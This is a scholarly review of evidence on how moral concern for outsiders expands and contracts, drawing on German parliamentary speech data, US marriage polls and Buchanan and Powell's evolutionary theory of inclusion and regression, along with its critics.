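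From the start of the twentieth century until the 2010s, solidarity was more common than anti-solidarity. It peaked in the decades after the Second World War, and in some months between 1949 and 1957 it outnumbered anti-solidarity by about ten to one. Much of this solidarity was with expellees, ethnic Germans driven out of central and eastern Europe, and speakers appealed to their suffering and to a shared nationality. People whom speakers called "foreigners" met more hostility, though they too received more solidarity than anti-solidarity. The post-war peak is poor evidence for an inclusivist morality, because a German who cared only about other Germans could have given many of the same speeches.

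Some of the solidarity was also strategic in Buchanan and Powell's sense. Kostikova and colleagues count it as solidarity when a speaker welcomes immigrants because the economy needs qualified workers.

Since 2019 anti-solidarity with migrants has exceeded solidarity for the first time since the war. The right-wing AfD, which entered the federal parliament in 2017, accounts for 53.3 per cent of the anti-solidarity between 2009 and 2025. The conservative CDU/CSU and the liberal FDP also moved towards anti-solidarity, after mostly expressing solidarity in 2009–2015, and the first shifts came before the AfD had any seats. When the researchers checked the models' recent anti-solidarity labels by hand, they judged at most 11.3 per cent to be clear errors. That is too few to close the gap, so the reversal does not seem to be a product of the method.

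The reversal is evidence that a gain can be lost, but it probably concerns moral weight more than standing. Someone who wants to admit fewer refugees, or to pay them lower benefits, may still think it would be wrong to let them drown. The comparison with the 1950s is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the debates then were mostly about Germans and the recent ones are mostly about people from other countries. The change within the CDU/CSU since 2015 is better evidence because it happened in one party over a few years.

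The early part of the series is much less reliable. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between annotators from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.62 for the first batch of passages but 0.47 for a second batch that the researchers added to cover the years before 1950. The models also did worse on the older material. Kostikova and colleagues do not trust the apparent shift of the 1890s enough to interpret it. They leave out 1930 to 1949 because the Nazis quickly sidelined parliament and few debates survive, so the series does not cover the most murderous exclusion in German history.

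### Surveys repeated over decades

Surveys provide direct evidence of people's attitudes, but only for the period since polling began. Gallup first asked Americans in 1958 whether they approved of marriage between Black and white people, and 4 per cent said yes. Its approval figure passed 50 per cent in 1997 and 75 per cent in 2004. The latest reading, reported in *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021), was 94 per cent.

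Few surveys show a larger change in opinion than those on interracial marriage. The Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans in 1967, thirty years before most Americans approved of such marriages. In 2013, 87 per cent of Americans approved, including 96 per cent of Black respondents and 84 per cent of white respondents. The rise must therefore have involved a great many white Americans changing their answers or being replaced by a younger generation with different views.

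Some respondents may say they approve of interracial marriage only because they think that answer is respectable. But almost nobody thought so in 1958, so the public norm has clearly changed. The question covers only one part of racial equality, since a person can approve of interracial marriage and still discriminate when hiring or letting a flat.

Support for same-sex marriage rose faster but has recently slipped. In 1996, 27 per cent of Americans thought such marriages should be legal. Support passed half in the early 2010s, shortly before the Supreme Court legalised them nationwide in 2015, and reached 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023. Gallup's *Same-Sex Relations, Marriage Still Supported by Most in U.S.* (2024) reported 69 per cent, and by May 2026 support was 65 per cent. The share who consider gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable has fallen to 62 per cent, which Gallup describes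 as the lowest since 2016. Acceptance of changing one's gender has fallen by eight points in five years, to 38 per cent.

Polls show that support for same-sex marriage has fallen since 2023, as has support on related questions. A single poll can easily be off by a few points, but chance is unlikely to explain all of these declines. Most of the drop is among Republicans, only 37 per cent of whom now support legal same-sex marriage (Fortune, 2026).

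These questions do not measure whether people think gay people matter morally. Greater acceptance of gay relationships may be only what Buchanan and Powell call proper demoralization. The marriage question is the better guide to moral weight because it concerns whether gay couples should have a legal right that other couples already have. The fall in support for gay marriage since 2023 has undone about a seventh of the gain since 1996.

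## Theories of why moral concern widens and narrows

A theory of the moral circle has to explain why it shrinks as well as why it grows. Pinker concentrates on its growth. He assumes that human nature has stayed much the same, and looks for outside changes that led people's peaceful motives to prevail over their violent ones.

### Pinker's five causes

Pinker attributes the decline in violence to the state, commerce, the growing influence of women, wider sympathy and reasoning. The state and commerce, which Elias also credited with the fall in homicide, can reduce violence without widening anyone's concern, because people have less need of revenge when the state punishes attackers and have a reason to keep their trading partners alive. Pinker adds that people are less likely to demonise those they trade with.

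Pinker uses "feminization" to mean that cultures have come to respect women's interests and values more. He expects this to reduce violence because men commit most of it. But respect for women's interests is itself a widening of moral concern, so it can't explain how women came to receive that concern. At most it can help explain why concern for others, such as children, grew later.

The other two causes relate directly to moral concern. Literacy, travel and mass media can lead people to take the perspective of those unlike themselves and so sympathise with them. Reasoning can lead people to stop privileging their own interests. Jetter's word counts provide little support for the claim about reasoning.

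Literacy can also narrow moral concern. A printer can publish a freed slave's memoir or a pamphlet alleging a Jewish conspiracy, and both may find sympathetic readers. Buchanan and Powell try to explain when people will be receptive to each.

### Evoconservatism and the inclusivist anomaly

Evoconservatives start from the conditions of the ice age, when small groups competed for scarce food and often fought. Groups whose members helped one another outlasted those whose members did not, but helping outsiders was usually wasteful or dangerous. Natural selection therefore favoured people who were generous to their own group and wary of everyone else. Evoconservatives, such as the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, infer that human nature sets narrow limits on inclusion. In *Butchering Benevolence Moral Progress beyond the Expanding Circle*, Sauer (2019) reports that some go further and hold that progressive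 societies have already begun to overstretch our moral psychology. He cites studies in which people felt concern for one identifiable victim but markedly less when there were two.

Buchanan and Powell accept much of this account of where morality came from, but argue that if it were the whole story, a good deal of present-day morality would not exist. They call this the inclusivist anomaly, and it has four parts. Many people now think that cruelty to an animal wrongs the animal itself, that nobody is exempt from moral rules because of their race or sex, and that all human beings have rights their own governments must respect. They also give moral status to people who can neither help nor threaten them, such as the severely disabled, and many countries spend heavily on these people's legal rights even when money is short.

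Wider moral concern would have put people at a disadvantage in the ice age. Hunters who thought that animals had moral worth would have eaten less. A group that applied its moral rules to outsiders would have been vulnerable to groups that did not, and would have lost chances to exploit weaker neighbours.

According to Buchanan and Powell, the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that wide moral concern may now serve people's own interests, although it did not in the past, because the poor and oppressed increasingly have the technology to retaliate. Buchanan and Powell reply that farm animals cannot retaliate, and that the harm from neglecting the world's poor falls mostly on the poor themselves.

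The anomaly is a good argument against any limit that people have already passed, but it is not evidence about limits they have not yet reached. Buchanan and Powell concede that nobody yet knows how elastic the "leash" of evolution will prove. Much of their evidence also consists of laws and public spending that required fairly little sacrifice from each citizen, so it does not show how much people would give up for outsiders in a crisis.

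### Moral armour

Buchanan and Powell use the example of the water flea to explain how a groupish species could become inclusive. Some species of water flea grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so a flea in safe water does better without it. Biologists call this adaptive plasticity, an evolved capacity to develop different traits in different environments.

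Buchanan and Powell propose that exclusivist morality is like the armour a water flea grows when it detects predators. People develop it when they detect signs that outsiders may attack them, exploit them, compete for their resources or infect them. But a group that treats all strangers as enemies loses trade, marriage partners and allies. There is evidence that early humans traded over long distances and married outside their groups, which they could hardly have done if hostility to strangers had been automatic. Buchanan and Powell say that moral exclusion varies by degree, unlike the flea's armour, which is either present or absent.

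People are too suspicious of strangers, and there is an evolutionary explanation for this. Suppose that one stranger in a hundred is dangerous, that a person who trusts a dangerous stranger loses 200 units, and that a person who avoids a harmless one loses 1 unit in missed trade. Someone who trusts everybody then loses an average of 2 units per stranger (0.01 × 200), while someone who avoids everybody loses only 0.99 (0.99 × 1). Avoiding everybody is therefore the better policy, even though it is mistaken 99 times out of 100. Buchanan and Powell think that natural selection for this kind of caution explains why people who hear of one violent outsider tend to conclude that the whole group is violent, but do not generalise in the same way from an outsider's good deeds.

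They draw three hypotheses from this model:

- Inclusivist morality is a luxury good. It is likely to be widespread and stable only where people have overcome the harsh conditions of early human life, such as deadly infections, severe scarcity and a lack of institutions for peaceful dealings between groups.
- Inclusivist gains can erode if those conditions return, or if enough people believe that they have returned.
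- People can come to believe this falsely, through normal cognitive biases and unreliable sources of information, especially when powerful people have an interest in spreading the belief.

According to this theory, inclusion requires security, but people also have to invent and spread inclusive moral ideas.

### Nazi Germany as a case of regression

Jews had equal legal rights throughout the German Empire from 1871, but the Nazis took away their citizenship in 1935. Buchanan and Powell use Nazi Germany as one of their main examples of the loss of earlier gains.

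The Great Depression had made life in Germany harsher, but the threat the Nazis described was mostly imaginary. According to Buchanan and Powell, Nazi leaders believed that nations were in a struggle in which the losers would be subjugated and eventually become extinct. They also believed that a country had to control all the resources its economy needed within its own borders. People who accept both beliefs think they live in something like the ice age, with nations rather than tribes competing to survive.

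The Nazis spread their beliefs through people the public trusted. A manual told schoolteachers to teach the Golden Rule but to make clear that it applied only to racial comrades. Propagandists portrayed Jews as a bacillus and as rats carrying plague, which provoked disgust and fear of disease and made it easier to treat Jews as less than human. Buchanan and Powell see such efforts as unintended evidence of earlier progress, because nobody would have needed to teach Germans that Jews were subhuman if most of them had not already thought that people deserve consideration simply for being human.

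The belief then helped to create the conditions it described. Germany, Italy and Japan wrecked the institutions for peaceful cooperation between states, and the world became as dangerous as their leaders had said it was. The democracies' own commitments weakened in turn, and they often used dehumanising propaganda, partly to justify bombing German and Japanese civilians.

All three hypotheses fit this history. But the United States also went through the Depression, with about a quarter of its workforce unemployed in 1933, and it did not become a dictatorship or strip a minority of citizenship as Germany did. This is not a counterexample, because Buchanan and Powell do not claim to give sufficient conditions for regression. It does mean that their theory explains the imagery of vermin and infection in Nazi propaganda better than it explains why the Nazis came to power in Germany.

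### Evidence on disease, markets and security

Buchanan and Powell draw on research by Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill, who found a strong correlation across cultures between infectious disease and a cluster of traits that includes xenophobia and ethnocentrism. They add that epidemics often lead people to treat foreigners harshly, even far from the outbreak. Their examples are the recent Ebola epidemic and an outbreak of Mexican typhus in the early twentieth century.

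The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because countries are not independent cases. Denmark, Norway and Sweden all have little infectious disease and fairly liberal attitudes, but they also share a long history, related languages and a similar level of wealth, so counting them as three separate confirmations exaggerates the evidence. Infectious disease is also most common in hot, poor and badly governed countries, and poverty or bad government could produce distrust of outsiders even without disease. It is also not obvious that shunning strangers protects people from disease, since most people catch infections from family and neighbours. Buchanan and Powell would answer that foreigners may carry diseases to which a group has no immunity. That was true when Europeans reached the Americas, but it is less clear how often it was true of neighbouring bands in the ice age.

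Experiments on markets give more direct evidence that upbringing matters. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his collaborators had people in many societies play the ultimatum game, in which one player offers to split a sum of money with a stranger and both get nothing if the stranger refuses. People from societies with developed markets made much fairer offers. These offers may have been prudent, because the stranger can refuse a low one, but Sauer notes that people in market societies also tend to be fairer in games such as the dictator game, where the other player has no say. These experiments support the claim that treatment of strangers varies with social conditions, but they do not bear on concern for beings who cannot trade.

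Buchanan and Powell support the luxury good hypothesis mainly with historical evidence. Opposition to slavery and laws protecting animals became widespread only after productivity began to rise sharply in Britain and western Europe in the mid-eighteenth century. But many other things changed in the same period, and Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, during a long war with France. Buchanan and Powell also cite research linking economic downturns to racist and xenophobic behaviour, and note that people in failed states and war zones cling to their own group and distrust others more.

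A recent comparison between countries gives the luxury good hypothesis little support. *Moral expansiveness around the world* (Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues, 2023) used data collected in 2019 and 2020 from 6,665 people, with an average age of 22, in 41 university samples from countries including Uganda, Pakistan and Japan. Participants placed 30 entities, including relatives, foreigners, villains, animals and plants, on a diagram of concentric circles. Each entity scored 3 points in the inner circle of moral concern, 2 in the outer circle, 1 on the fringes and 0 outside, for a maximum total of 90. The average total was 45.9, with a standard deviation of 13.2.

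None of national income, general prosperity, democracy or the homicide rate predicted these scores. Scores were 0.56 points lower with higher national income (95 per cent confidence interval −2.26 to 1.14) and 0.37 points higher with a higher homicide rate (−0.86 to 1.60). These figures are probably for a difference of one standard deviation in the predictor. Rich countries also tend to be prosperous and democratic, which makes it hard to separate the effects of these conditions. But all differences between countries accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in scores, so national conditions could not have explained much even together.

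Trust was a better predictor of how widely people's moral concern extends. Within countries, people who trusted others more scored 0.88 points higher (0.56 to 1.21), which is statistically clear but only about 7 per cent of a standard deviation. Kirkland and colleagues write that the link also holds between countries, but the interval for their estimate of 0.25 includes zero (−0.70 to 1.20). They also point out that wider concern could make people more trusting, rather than the reverse.

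This counts against the simplest version of the luxury good hypothesis but doesn't refute it. University students in poor countries mostly come from better-off families and may have grown up fairly safe. A total score can also hide what matters most here, because someone who drops foreigners from the circle and adds forests may keep the same total.

### Inclusion where conditions are harsh

Sauer argues that Buchanan and Powell have conceded the main point to their opponents. Poor and violent places need inclusion most, because people there suffer most from discrimination and ethnic conflict. If inclusion is a luxury good, those places cannot attain it.

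Sauer proposes two ways for reformers to avoid relying on sympathy. They can work on disgust instead, because culture strongly influences what disgusts people. In parts of India, for example, disgust at menstruation helps to sustain the mistreatment of women, and Sauer thinks it may be easier to remove that disgust than to increase men's sympathy. Reformers can also build institutions that make individual psychology less important. In a market, for example, millions of people cooperate to make a pen without caring about one another.

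Buchanan and Powell's book, though published before Sauer's article, contains part of an answer to it. Evoconservatives think the limits on inclusion are fixed, whereas Buchanan and Powell think they change with conditions. Buchanan and Powell therefore recommend reducing disease, raising incomes, improving physical security and building institutions for peaceful cooperation, which includes much of what Sauer wants. They still differ from Sauer on how to begin. Safe conditions encourage inclusion and inclusion helps create safe conditions, so a country with neither may struggle to gain either. Sauer is probably right that something other than sympathy often has to come first.

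But markets are a poor substitute for moral concern. A baker has a reason to treat me well as long as I can pay. Pigs and people with severe disabilities have little or nothing to sell, so a market gives nobody a reason to treat them well for their own sake. Disgust, by contrast, is too easy to redirect, as the Nazis showed.

### From tolerance to equal status

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, philosophers who defend biomedical moral enhancement, accept the evolutionary explanation but object that it does not explain how morality becomes inclusive in the full sense Buchanan and Powell intend. They even think the explanation rules out full inclusiveness, since Buchanan and Powell hold that human altruism is essentially parochial.

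People who feel safe may stop fearing foreigners without thinking that foreigners matter as much as they do. Buchanan and Powell recognise this, and expect that for most of history even peaceful groups treated outsiders according to self-interest. To explain how people come to include outsiders more fully, they appeal to what they call open-ended normativity, the capacity to state the rules one has been following, criticise them and change them. This answers the charge that their theory makes full inclusion impossible. But they write that a comprehensive account of how such thinking changes whole societies is beyond the scope of their book, so Persson and Savulescu are right that an important part of the explanation is missing.

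In their 2019 review of Buchanan and Powell, Michael Brownstein and Daniel Kelly argue that British abolitionism looks sudden but depended on norms and informal institutions that had accumulated over thousands of generations. Theorists of cultural evolution study how such norms and institutions spread and survive. Buchanan and Powell reject these theories for neglecting moral reflection, but Brownstein and Kelly reply that the theories already include it as one source of the new ideas that people then adopt or forget. It seems Buchanan and Powell could accept this point with little change to their own theory.

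Brownstein and Kelly also worry that inclusion may displace close relationships. They suspect that the large states, corporations and markets that accompanied the spread of inclusive values have weakened families and local communities. They cite a study of 1.55 million people in 166 countries in which strong social relationships were "virtually necessary" for being very happy. The study doesn't show that wider concern damages these relationships, and a person can support human rights and still look after their parents. Buchanan and Powell do say that more inclusion is not always better, and leave open how to balance it against special ties.

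### Innateness and liberal assumptions

Buchanan and Powell think that bias towards one's own group is at least partly innate, because it appears in every culture and by about the age of three. Clarke (2019), in *The Space Between*, replies that three is not very early and that children could learn the bias. Close relatives do most of the childcare, so children learn that they usually get what they want from people who look like them. The bias could also appear in every culture without being innate, since cooking is universal and nobody thinks it is innate.

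If Clarke is right, evoconservatism is even weaker, since there would be no inborn tribalism to limit inclusion. Buchanan and Powell say that their case against evoconservatism needs only a flexible capacity for moral response, whether or not it is an adaptation. Clarke's view would be a bigger problem for their theory of regression, which says that talk about vermin and parasites is powerful because it triggers evolved responses to threat. If people learn these responses, Buchanan and Powell need another explanation of why such similar imagery worked in Germany and Rwanda.

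Clarke also objects that women hardly appear in a story about hunting and war. She offers an alternative in which morality began with childcare. Human children depend on others for about fifteen years, and mothers in hunter-gatherer societies give birth every two or three years, almost twice as often as chimpanzees. These mothers could manage only with help from grandmothers, siblings and other members of the group, and all these carers had to read others' needs and control their own impulses. Clarke grants that this might change Buchanan and Powell's account only a little, because maternal care can be as parochial as loyalty among warriors.

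Clarke's last objection concerns liberalism. She imagines humans merging into a collective mind like the Borg in *Star Trek*, whose members cooperate perfectly and have no individuality. If moral progress meant more cooperation, this would be progress, yet it seems horrible. Clarke concludes that Buchanan and Powell also value the separateness of persons and ought to defend that value explicitly. But on their account, inclusion means giving individuals moral status, not increasing cooperation, and the Borg ignore the status of everyone they absorb. Buchanan and Powell also say openly that they write as liberals, although Clarke is right that they do little to persuade a reader who isn't one.

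### How to test the theory

The claim that imagined threats can cause exclusion is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If exclusion follows an economic collapse, defenders can point to harsh conditions. If it grows in good times, as the American eugenics movement did in the 1920s, they can say that people believed they were in danger. Eugenicists did warn that the "unfit" were having so many children that civilisation would collapse. If people stay inclusive during a war, defenders can say that they may not have felt threatened enough, or that their culture was slow to change. Sauer remarks that belief alone may determine whether people become exclusivist, since those who fail to notice harsh conditions may not do so.

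Buchanan and Powell reply that philosophers no longer treat falsifiability as the gold standard, and that the question is whether the model helps to explain things. That standard is too weak, because a theory that can accommodate any outcome gives no reason to expect one rather than another. The direction of cause and effect is also unclear, because people who already despise a group will readily believe that it is dangerous.

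A fair test would therefore measure people's sense of threat before their exclusion of others. Researchers could ask the same people every year how likely they think they are to lose their job, catch a serious disease or become a victim of crime, without mentioning any minority. If the theory is right, those who become more afraid should later become more hostile to outsiders, and their hostility should fade when their fear does. To test the effect of false beliefs, researchers could compare districts that received a propagandist's radio broadcasts with similar districts where hills blocked the signal. If hostility rose equally in both, that would count against the third hypothesis.

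Buchanan and Powell would also have to predict how quickly people's attitudes change. Clarke points out that a water flea can grow its armour only during a short period, and the result is then fixed for life. If people's responses are fixed in a similar way, a generation that grew up in danger should stay exclusivist even when it is later safe, and attitudes should shift mainly as older people die. If the response can switch on and off throughout life, the same adults should change within a few years, as many German politicians have done on migration since 2015. Buchanan and Powell allow for change both within and across generations, so at present either result would fit their theory.
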